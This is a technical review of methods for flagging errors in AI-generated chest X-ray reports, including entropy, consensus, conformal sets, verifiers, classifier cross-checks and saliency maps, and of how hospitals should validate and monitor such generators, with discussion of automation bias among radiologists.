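*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) estimates a model's uncertainty from a single pass. Sadanandan and Behzadan asked MedGemma-4B yes-or-no questions about findings and measured how evenly it divided its probability between the two answers. This predicted which answers would change when they reworded the question, with an AUC of about 0.82 both on MIMIC-CXR and on PadChest, a Spanish collection that they treat as new to the model. When they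 accepted only the most certain 80% of answers, the error rate fell to 3.3%. The PadChest result is encouraging, but the AUC measures how well the method detects unstable answers rather than wrong ones, and a full report is harder to check than a yes or no.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, kept the repeated sampling. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered 706 questions about medical images 15 times, and the same model then grouped its answers by meaning. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the entropy is

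$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_{10} p_i$$

which is 0 when all 15 answers agree and 1.18 when all differ. Keeping only the questions with an entropy of at most 0.3 raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3%, though it left fewer than half of the questions.

The filter failed on questions about abnormalities, which matter most for reports. GPT-4.1 answered 31 of the 125 such questions consistently enough to pass, but only three of those answers (9.7%) were right. That is slightly worse than its 12.8% accuracy on all 125.

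Consistency measures how repeatable a model's answer is, and a wrong answer can be as repeatable as a right one. If ten independent readers each had a 30% chance of missing an effusion, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. Ten samples from one generator aren't independent, because they come from the same network and the same image. If the network doesn't detect a faint effusion, it may write "no effusion" in all ten samples, and RadFlag would treat that as strong support.

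Training data can cause such repeated errors. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), radiologists reread X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert dataset. When at least one of two readers saw a definitely or probably enlarged heart, the original report omitted it in up to 43.8% of cases. A generator trained to imitate these reports learns to omit the finding too.

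### Choosing the draft that agrees with the others

Agreement between drafts can also help to choose one. Clinical Consensus Selection, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CCS*, introduced in May 2026, samples eight drafts and measures how similar each is to the other seven. The score of draft $y_i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} U(y_i, y_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of drafts and $U$ is a measure of similarity. The method returns the draft with the highest score. In the main version, $U$ is the cosine similarity of the two drafts' embeddings.

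The team trained its own models only on MIMIC-CXR and also tested the method on IU X-ray and CheXpert Plus. The table gives CheXbert F1 on five diseases for three existing generators, first for a single sampled draft and then for the chosen draft.

| Generator | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-ray | CheXpert Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.249 → 0.255 | 0.064 → 0.070 | 0.320 → 0.323 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 0.571 → 0.601 | 0.420 → 0.427 | 0.490 → 0.546 |
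| Libra | 0.579 → 0.599 | 0.410 → 0.458 | 0.505 → 0.573 |

Every score rose, as did the other clinical scores, so the benefit seems to carry over to other hospitals. But most of the gains are small, and no radiologist reviewed the chosen reports. The Stanford result may also be based on few studies, since most CheXpert Plus reports lack a findings section.

The method can't correct an error that all eight drafts share, and it can even favour omissions. If three drafts mention a small effusion and five don't, one of the five will probably be selected because they agree with each other. Zhang, Li and colleagues call this "silence bias" and find it mainly when $U$ compares disease labels, since drafts agree most easily when they report nothing wrong. They argue that their embedding model is less prone to it, and F1 did rise for all five diseases on MIMIC-CXR. They call this version of $U$ "image-grounded"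 because they trained the embedding model on X-rays paired with reports. But according to a footnote, the comparison uses only the drafts, so the selection step doesn't check them against the patient's X-ray.

### A set of drafts with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives the doctor a set of drafts instead of picking one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains at least one acceptable report.

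A simplified version shows where the guarantee comes from. Take 99 past patients whose drafts radiologists have already judged. For each patient, count how many drafts the generator had to write before it produced an acceptable one, and put the 99 counts in order. Let $k$ be the 70th smallest. If a new patient is like the others, their count is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so

$$P(\text{an acceptable report among the first } k \text{ drafts}) \geq \frac{70}{100}$$

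The result doesn't assume that the generator is good, but a poor generator has a larger $k$. The guarantee is an average over patients, so it could hold for nearly everyone with a normal X-ray and fail for most people with a complicated one. It also doesn't identify which draft is acceptable.

In November 2026, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues tested this in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*. They had the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma write ten reports for the first study of each of the 293 patients in the MIMIC-CXR test set. Two radiologists then assessed all ten reports for 97 of the patients while viewing the X-rays. For each of 12 categories, such as effusion, heart and foreign material, the radiologists rated whether it was relevant to the patient and whether the report got it right. A report was admissible only if it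 was correct in every relevant category.

Only 39.4% of the generated reports were admissible, compared with 69% of the original reports (67 of 97). MedGemma had trained on other patients from this hospital, so these results don't measure how well it works at a hospital it was not trained on.

The team tested two conformal methods, CLM and SCOPE-Gen. It calibrated them on the 196 patients without radiologists' ratings, treating a draft as acceptable if its CheXbert F1 was at least 0.4. It then used the radiologists' ratings to check how often the sets for the other 97 patients contained an admissible report. The table shows the versions that score a set by counting.

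| Method | Target | Sets with an admissible report | Average drafts in a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE-Gen | 70% | 67% | 5.0 |
| CLM | 70% | 75% | 9.6 |
| SCOPE-Gen | 55% | 53% | 2.0 |
| CLM | 55% | 77% | 10.0 |

SCOPE-Gen came close to its targets, and with 97 patients the shortfalls could easily be chance. The near match may also be partly luck, because the guarantee covered CheXbert's definition of an acceptable report, and CheXbert F1 did not correlate positively with the radiologists' verdicts (−0.13, against 0.70 for GREEN). When the team raised the CheXbert cut-off to 0.6, neither method could produce a usable set for the 70% target.

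Calibrating on the radiologists' own verdicts avoids the mismatch but makes the sets of drafts less practical. For the 70% target, SCOPE-Gen's counting version needed an average of 8.6 of the ten drafts. CLM's counting version produced a usable set in only six of 100 random splits of the patients. A doctor could probably write the report faster than read eight or nine drafts, some of them wrong.

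The last row of the table also shows how strongly the drafts share errors. At least one of the ten drafts was admissible for only 77% of patients, so about 22 of the 97 had no admissible report. If each draft had an independent 39.4% chance of being admissible, all ten would fail for $0.606^{10} = 0.7\%$ of patients, or fewer than one of the 97. So for roughly a fifth of patients, drawing more samples from MedGemma mostly produced more unacceptable reports.

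The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that new patients and calibration patients must be like random draws from the same group. Kontogeorgis and colleagues used one study per patient because several studies of the same person would resemble each other. A change of hospital breaks the assumption. A different share of normal studies is enough to do this, and it also changed MAIRA-2's overall error rate. If sets of five drafts contain an acceptable report for 90% of normal studies and 50% of abnormal ones, they succeed for the promised 70% of patients where half the studies are normal, but for only 58% where a fifth are. The output would not reveal the change. RadFlag's cut-off comes from a related conformal method, so its limit on false flags has the same weakness. The November study used only Boston patients, so it could not measure how far coverage falls elsewhere.

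### The model's internal states

A generator's internal numbers may contain signs of an error that don't appear in its text. ReXTrust, built for MedVersa by Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024), uses the 4,096 numbers that one of MedVersa's middle layers computes for each token. A small network combines these numbers across a statement to estimate the risk that the statement is hallucinated, with "hallucinated" defined much as it is for RadFlag. On 424 Boston studies, ReXTrust reached an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.800 for RadFlag, and needed no extra samples.

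ReXTrust did well on statements about effusions but worse on those about pneumothorax and tubes. It can also flag denials such as "no pneumothorax", because it scores them like any other statement. In one published example, however, MedVersa generated a statement that there was no definite consolidation, which the reference report did not support, and ReXTrust gave it a risk of only 8%.

A bigger problem is that the numbers mean something different in each model. In *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025) retrained ReXTrust on reports by MAIRA-2. It had an AUC of 0.819 on MAIRA-2's reports, but on reports by another generator, CheXagent, its AUC was 0.411, worse than guessing, and it flagged none of the hallucinated sentences. A hospital that updated its generator might have to rebuild the check.

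Thomas and colleagues' own verifier is a small language model that takes the indication, the technique, the comparison line and the draft so far as input, then estimates whether the next sentence is correct. The larger of the two versions scored 0.841 on MAIRA-2's reports and 0.754 on CheXagent's, so it worked much better when the generator changed.

But the verifier isn't given the X-ray. If two patients have the same indication and the same draft, it must score both drafts the same, even if only one patient has an effusion. It has evidently learned which sentences tend to be wrong in which circumstances. These tendencies depend on how common each disease is and how radiologists write, so the scores could be less accurate at another hospital. Thomas and colleagues tested the verifier only on MIMIC-CXR and recommend tests on other datasets.

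### Linking statements to image regions

A check that examines the X-ray itself could avoid this problem. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to judge whether a reported finding is real and draw a box on the X-ray where it should be. A program compares the box with the location given in the report, so the check can catch an effusion reported on the wrong side. The group's earlier fact-checker read whole sentences and was sensitive to writing style. The new one first converts each sentence to a standard form, which should help at hospitals with different reporting styles.

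To train the model, the team took real findings and reversed them, moved them or swapped them for others, which gave over 27 million examples. The model judged 90% to 94% of findings correctly on four datasets, one of them from Vietnam, but it had already seen data from these hospitals in training. Most of the examples were also fake. If the test had the same mix as the published totals, a program that called every finding fake would be right about 91% of the time on the MS-CXR dataset, where the model scored 94%. On the Vietnamese data, that program would be right at most 73% of the time, while the model scored 90%.

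The team also compared its error scores with scores based on the true findings and found a concordance of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. It calculated this from average scores for seven generators on each dataset. Mistakes on individual reports can cancel out in an average, so the result is stronger evidence for using the model to compare generators than for using it to check one patient's report.

*CogRad* (2026) builds a similar check into the generator. A verifier scores each sentence of the draft against evidence from the image, and if a score falls below a threshold such as 0.5, the system rewrites the report, up to twice. The verifier's judgement is also used to train the system. This may reduce invented findings, but the generator could also learn to repeat the verifier's mistakes.

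### Heatmaps at a new hospital

Many imaging systems display a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the output. A doctor might reasonably distrust a finding if the heatmap highlights the patient's shoulder. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether these maps can flag errors by image classifiers, which output labels instead of reports. They trained two classifiers on NIH X-rays and also tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi.

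They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of heat inside the chest by the share of the image the chest occupies. They then tested how well this ratio, or the classifier's own confidence, separated correct positive findings from false ones. The table gives AUCs for one of the classifiers, DenseNet-121. The last column shows the change from adding the heatmap measure to an error detector fitted on NIH data that already used two confidence measures.

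| Test site | Confidence | Heatmap | Change from adding the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

The heatmap was no better than guessing at the first two sites. It carried some information in Hanoi, but adding it made the detector worse there because the detector had learned the opposite pattern at NIH. Findings with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong at NIH but more likely to be right in Hanoi. The second classifier's heatmaps added almost nothing either.

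The heatmap probably does little to catch errors, because in DenseNet-121 the values of the full map add up to the classifier's score for the disease, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map shows where the classifier found its evidence, but it doesn't independently check whether the disease is present. When the classifier confidently reports an effusion that isn't there, it has found what it treats as strong evidence in the chest, just as it does for a real effusion.

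When a generator displays a heatmap or box beside each sentence, a plausible location is therefore weak evidence that the finding is real. The study doesn't settle this for reports, because it didn't test any generators or how radiologists would use the maps. Its measure also only distinguishes the chest from the rest of the image, and a box around the wrong part of a lung could still expose an error.

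### A second opinion from a classifier

A separate classifier can raise a finding that the draft never mentions. RAD-LINTER, which Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, presented in November 2026, works this way. An existing image classifier scores the X-ray for nine findings. A small language model then compares the scores with the report and looks for three kinds of disagreement:

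- a high score (the cut-off is 0.6) for a finding that the report denies or leaves out
- a high score for a finding that the report describes as uncertain
- a low score (the cut-off is 0.2) for a finding that the report asserts

Cheng and colleagues designed their test so that a program would need both the report and the scores. They took two Indiana reports that differed on one finding and paired each report with a high and a low score for that finding, both taken from other patients. The report and score agree in two of the four pairs, so a program that reads only the report can't do better than 50%. RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a set of keyword rules. The two did about equally well on omissions, and RAD-LINTER's advantage came from the other pairs, which depend more on how the report words a finding.

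The 98.5% shows that the language model can compare a report with nine numbers, but it doesn't measure how many real errors the system would catch, because the pairs were artificial, radiologists wrote the reports, and a disagreement counted as correct even if the classifier was wrong about the patient.

The classifier is likely to be the weak point at a new hospital. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, DenseNet-121 still ranked Stanford's X-rays fairly well for oedema, with an AUC of 0.83. But with the cut-off chosen on NIH data, its sensitivity fell from 42% to under 1%, and it detected only one of Stanford's 121 oedema cases. A cross-check with that cut-off would have flagged almost no reports for missing oedema, and a radiologist might have assumed that the reports hadn't missed any. A hospital therefore has to reset the cut-offs on its own patients.

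False alarms are the other difficulty. Between 47% and 66% of the positive findings in that study were wrong. The share could be higher among alarms about omissions, because a competent draft already mentions many of the real findings, so the findings missing from it would more often be the classifier's mistakes.

### Findings that no draft mentions

The approaches differ most in how they deal with an effusion that the generator misses every time.

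| Approach | Could it reveal the missed effusion? | Data from outside the training hospital |
|---|---|---|
| RadFlag | No | None |
| Clinical Consensus Selection | No | Indiana and Stanford |
| Conformal sets of drafts | No | None |
| ReXTrust; Thomas and colleagues' verifier | Only if the draft denies it | None |
| Mahmood and colleagues' fact-checker | Only if the draft denies it | None; test data from the training sources |
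| RAD-LINTER | Yes, if the classifier detects it | Indiana reports in artificial pairs |

RadFlag checks whether the other sampled reports support the draft, but a program could also detect omissions by looking for findings that appear in those reports and not in the draft. If a generator leaves out an effusion 70% of the time, the probability that at least one of ten independent samples mentions it is $1 - 0.7^{10} = 97\%$. No number of samples would reveal an effusion that the generator leaves out every time.

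A classifier can catch findings that a generator misses only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a generator misses 40 of 100 effusions and a classifier misses 20. If their errors are unrelated, the classifier will detect about 32 of the 40 that the generator missed. If both tend to miss the same faint effusions, it may detect only 20. Their errors are likely to overlap when both were trained on radiologists' reports, as Chapagai and colleagues' classifiers were, using labels that a program had extracted from the text. If those reports often leave out an enlarged heart, both the generator and the classifier can learn to miss it.

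## What would show that a model is reliable at a new hospital?

The best evidence that a generator works at a new hospital is a test on that hospital's own patients. A careful hospital would first have experts check the model's draft reports for past cases, then run it on live cases without showing anyone the output, and only then let radiologists use it, with regular checks. The published evidence from real use, including two announcements that made news in late 2026, covers only parts of this process.

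### A test on past cases

The hospital should first check with the developer that none of its images or reports went into training. It should then take every chest X-ray from a fixed period, including portable and poor-quality images, because someone picking cases can easily leave out the difficult ones. Consecutive cases include few rare diseases, so the hospital will probably need an extra sample of those and should keep that sample's results separate.

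Normal and abnormal studies need separate results, because the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of patients. Each important finding also needs its own sensitivity and specificity.

The reference standard should be independent of both the model's draft and the original report. A same-day CT scan is a better reference than the X-ray for many findings, but doctors order CT mainly for sicker patients. For patients without a CT, two radiologists can each read the X-ray before seeing any report, and a third can settle disagreements.

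Radiologists should then rate the drafts alongside the hospital's own reports, without knowing which is which, because the model's error rate would be hard to judge on its own. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists rated each report by the generator MAIRA-X and each original report. They found sentence errors in 12.3% of the generated reports and 11.0% of the originals. The two rates are similar, but if the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, the true difference could be anything from about one percentage point in the model's favour to three and a half points against it. A hospital should therefore decide before the test how large a difference it would accept.

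### How many studies are enough

If the true rate of serious errors is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ randomly chosen studies is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that an error-free test leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 22 studies, the size of the Dalian test, the limit is about 13%. A hospital would need 59 studies without a serious error to lower it to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

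Measuring sensitivity takes more work, because only patients who have the finding count. To measure a sensitivity $s$ to within a margin $d$ (with 95% confidence), the number of positive cases is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, s(1-s)}{d^2}$$

For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of five points, this gives $3.84 \times 0.16 / 0.0025 = 246$ cases. The table shows how many consecutive studies a hospital would need, on average, to collect that many cases.

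| Share of studies with the finding | Within 10 points (62 cases) | Within 5 points (246 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 207 | 820 |
| 10% | 620 | 2,460 |
| 2% | 3,100 | 12,300 |

Searching old reports for the finding is much faster, but it leaves out the cases that the hospital's radiologists missed. Those are probably the harder ones, so the model's sensitivity would look too high.

Comparing two error rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, also takes a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

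$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

reports. If 5% of the radiologists' reports and 10% of the generator's contain a serious error, that is about 430 reports from each. Rating both reports for the same patients can reduce the number. The hospital should also use one study per patient, or allow for the similarity between studies of the same person.

### What reporting guidelines require

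Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper must disclose. STARD, the standard one for studies of diagnostic accuracy, asks researchers to state:

- whether the patients were a consecutive, random or convenience sample
- what the reference standard was, and whether the people applying it knew the test's result
- how they chose the sample size
- how the test's results compare with the standard, as counts and with confidence intervals

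STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds items to the STARD guideline on the datasets, the AI system and possible bias between groups of patients. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging last updated in 2024, also includes items on testing with outside data and analysis of the model's failures. DECIDE-AI covers early use in patient care, including safety and how staff interact with the system.

These checklists make weaknesses easier to see, but they don't set a pass mark. A study of only 22 patients could comply with every item. STARD's table of counts is designed for tests that give a positive or negative answer, so researchers have to break a generated report down into separate findings before they can fill it in.

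### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output, so patients face no risk from its mistakes. The hospital can also find problems that a test on stored cases would miss, such as images or records that arrive late.

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that drafts reports on X-rays of all body parts. From February to April 2024, Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital health system based in Chicago, ran a second program that searched the drafts for pneumothoraces that were new, unexpected and large enough to need urgent attention. This program logged its alerts without sending them to anyone.

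The program screened 97,651 studies and flagged 78, about one a day. According to the radiologists' final reports, 56 of the 78 patients had a pneumothorax. The flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists who alerted the clinical team did so after a median of 24.5 minutes. One patient with a large pneumothorax had gone home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later.

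The final reports contained 33 pneumothoraces that met the criteria and led a radiologist to contact the clinical team. The program had flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 73%, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 55% to 86%. If such cases kept occurring at the same rate, collecting 246 of them would take about 728,000 studies, or about 20 months of X-rays across the whole system.

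The trial also revealed a timing problem that a test on complete records would not have shown. Six of the flags that coincided with a call to the clinical team should not have gone out under the program's own rules, but the patient's location or earlier results reached the electronic record too late to stop them.

The sensitivity has an important limit, since it leaves out any pneumothorax that both the model and the radiologist missed. The alerts were silent, but some radiologists could already see the drafts, which may have influenced their final reports in a minority of cases.

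### Live use at Northwestern

The same study tested the drafts in ordinary work between November 2023 and April 2024. Twenty-two radiologists used them for 11,980 imaging studies, about four fifths of them chest X-rays, and edited them as they would a trainee's report. The average time per report fell from 189 seconds to 160, a drop of 15.5%. Times did not change significantly for a matched group of radiologists who didn't use the model.

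Northwestern University's *New AI Transforms Radiology with Speed, Accuracy Never Seen Before* (2025) highlights gains as high as 40% for some radiologists, but seven of the 22 became slower, according to the times for each radiologist in Huang and colleagues' supplement. Multiplying each radiologist's saving by their number of reports gives a total of about 61 hours, almost 80% of it from one radiologist. The average gain per radiologist doesn't depend on that person, because it remained significant whichever radiologist the team left out. But another hospital shouldn't expect to save 15.5% of its radiologists' total time.

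Radiologists rated 800 final reports, half of them written with the model, without knowing which were which. They interpreted each X-ray themselves before rating its report. The ratings for clinical accuracy did not differ significantly. This suggests that the model did not greatly reduce accuracy, but only 200 reports of each kind were for chest X-rays. If 5% of reports without the model had a critical error, a simple comparison of that size would probably detect a rise only if the rate reached about 13%. Radiologists later corrected 16 of the reports written without the model and 17 of those written with it. These counts are weak evidence, since someone has to notice an error before correcting it.

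None of this shows that the model would work elsewhere. Its developers trained it on 4.2 million studies from Northwestern itself, and the study was not randomised. The supplement does include a test of transfer, on MIMIC-CXR:

| Chest X-rays tested | RadCliQ-v0 (lower is better) | SembScore | RadGraph F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern, older studies held out of training | 2.94 | 0.469 | 0.254 | 0.218 |
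| Northwestern, studies from the live period | 3.24 | 0.454 | 0.291 | 0.126 |
| MIMIC-CXR, zero-shot | 4.02 | 0.362 | 0.163 | 0.021 |
| MIMIC-CXR, after further training there | 3.07 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.116 |

A model good enough for daily use in Chicago scored much worse on every measure in Boston. Differences in reporting style probably explain much of the fall in BLEU-4, but SembScore, which is less sensitive to wording, also fell by 20% from its level in the live period. The model was not given the reason for the examination, which it normally receives, and this may also have lowered its scores. Further training on 222,758 Boston studies restored the SembScore, although few hospitals have that many reports to train on.

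### Monitoring after the start

A model that passes a local test can still get worse when the hospital buys new X-ray machines, opens a new ward or installs an update. At Northwestern, machines made by Carestream took 86% of the X-rays in the study of reporting time but 56% of those in the silent trial, so the reporting-time study could miss a problem with another manufacturer's machines.

Monitoring usually starts with disagreements between the AI and the final reports. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes how Northwell, a health system in New York, did this for about 17 months with a program that detects blood clots in the lungs on CT. Software extracted the radiologists' conclusions from their reports, and staff checked every mismatch by hand. The AI and the radiologists disagreed in 2% of cases, and the AI was right in 23% of those. This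 method can't reveal errors that both the AI and the radiologist make.

Draft reports are harder to monitor because the final report is often an edited copy of the draft. If radiologists make fewer corrections, the drafts may have improved, or the radiologists may have stopped checking them closely. The hospital therefore needs a regular sample of studies that radiologists report without seeing the draft. Northwestern used such a sample for the live period in the table above.

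In that sample, BLEU-4, which compares wording, was 42% lower in the live period than on the older studies, while SembScore barely changed and RadGraph F1 rose. A hospital that monitored only wording could therefore have raised a false alarm. A likely reason for the drop is that the model takes a radiologist's name as input, which lets it imitate that person's style, and in live use it received the same name for every chest X-ray.

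Even with a good sample of 100 expert-checked reports a month, a hospital would need more than four months to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 5% to 10%. It can react sooner by tracking how often drafts mention each finding for each imaging machine. If reported effusions halve the week after a new machine arrives, someone should investigate before the next audit.

### First Read and Harrison.ai

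Two companies' draft-reporting systems were in the news around the start of December 2026. For both, the limits of the evidence are clearer in the company's own documents than in the short news reports.

Aidoc's First Read drafts reports on chest X-rays and CT scans. Yesil (2026), in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, reports that clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% on CT and 31% on chest X-rays with First Read. Aidoc gives the same figures in its announcement, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), but calls the study "preliminary" and the product "investigational". Independent radiologists rated more than 20,000 reports without knowing which had involved First Read. For chest X-rays, the rate of significant discrepancies was 3.3% with First Read and 4.8% without it, a difference of 15 per 1,000 studies.

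The study's blinding and size are strengths, but its result concerns radiologists working with First Read, so it doesn't show how accurate the drafts are. Whether First Read caused the difference depends on how cases ended up in each group. If radiologists used it more on simple cases, or if more careful radiologists chose to use it, the rates could differ even if the drafts had no effect. The overall figures also don't show whether it works at a hospital that contributed no training data.

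The other report, *FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts* (Yesil, 2026), covers the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decision to give Harrison.ai's software a Breakthrough Device Designation. According to Healthcare Dive, this status gives a device priority in the agency's review. It does not allow the company to sell the device. The company's release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), states that the FDA has neither cleared nor approved the software, and that only 16% of devices with this designation have received marketing authorisation.

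The release also reports that showing radiologists a draft cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In an internal test, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. This second result suggests that the drafts could help, but it doesn't show how many of those findings a radiologist would accept. A full assessment would also need the number of false findings in the drafts and the number of findings that the radiologist saw but the drafts lacked.

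First Read received the same designation in June 2026. Cognita CXR, another chest X-ray generator, had received it in March. Aidoc (2026) says First Read's designation covers four life-threatening findings, though it told Healthcare Dive that the product should eventually report on more than 100. So the designation isn't an FDA judgement on the whole report or on how the system performs at a particular hospital.

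### Do radiologists catch the errors?

Aidoc and Harrison.ai both emphasise that a radiologist will approve every report. On this view, a hospital can tolerate a model that makes mistakes, because the radiologist looks at the X-ray anyway and corrects the draft.

Some evidence suggests that AI drafts help radiologists. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* includes a prospective study in which pairs of junior radiologists reported on the same patients, one with an AI draft and one without. Reports written with a draft scored 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for those written without one, and agreed slightly better with senior radiologists' judgement. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes another study in which drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised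 sensitivity for several findings, though its corresponding author worked for the developer.

These are averages over good and bad drafts, and the results are much worse when the AI is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after being shown suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

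| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence is called automation bias. Experience sometimes protects against it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms reduced the share of readings in which inexperienced readers rated a normal brain scan as normal from 63% to 23%, but had no such effect on very experienced readers. Warnings may not be enough, since *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable.

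None of these experiments used a full draft report, which could be more persuasive than a simple suggestion or give readers more chances to notice that something is wrong. The closest result comes from a proofreading study described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, in which researchers put errors into radiology reports, including omissions and wrong sides. Finding the errors was the readers' only task, but senior radiologists found 89.3% of them, and a group of attending radiologists and residents found 80.0%.

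Radiologists' review of a model's drafts can work well at the hospital where the model was trained and still fail at a new one. Suppose radiologists miss 20% of effusions when working alone, but with a draft they miss 5% of the effusions it mentions and 40% of those it leaves out. They would then miss more effusions at a new hospital if the model left out more of them there.

| | Training hospital | New hospital |
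|---|---|---|
| Effusions missing from the draft | 30% | 60% |
| Effusions missing from the final report | $0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 15.5\%$ | $0.4 \times 5\% + 0.6 \times 40\% = 26\%$ |
| Effusions missed without any draft | 20% | 20% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how drafts could go from helping the same radiologists to harming them, even if they checked just as carefully. Radiologists might become more careful once they noticed the drafts were poor. A study from Seoul in Imaging Technology News (2023) gives some support for this, because readers were more easily swayed by a highly accurate AI than by a less accurate one. But the less accurate AI didn't improve their readings.

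A hospital can measure how incorrect drafts affect its own radiologists before any patient is at risk. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with sham AI results that were wrong for 12 patients. A hospital could do the same with draft reports on past cases. It would need to deliberately omit findings in more than the four cases used in that study, because an estimate from four cases would be very imprecise. Once the model is in use, the hospital could randomly assign X-rays to be reported with or without a draft and have blinded radiologists check the final reports against the images. Random assignment would prevent radiologists from using the drafts only for easy cases.
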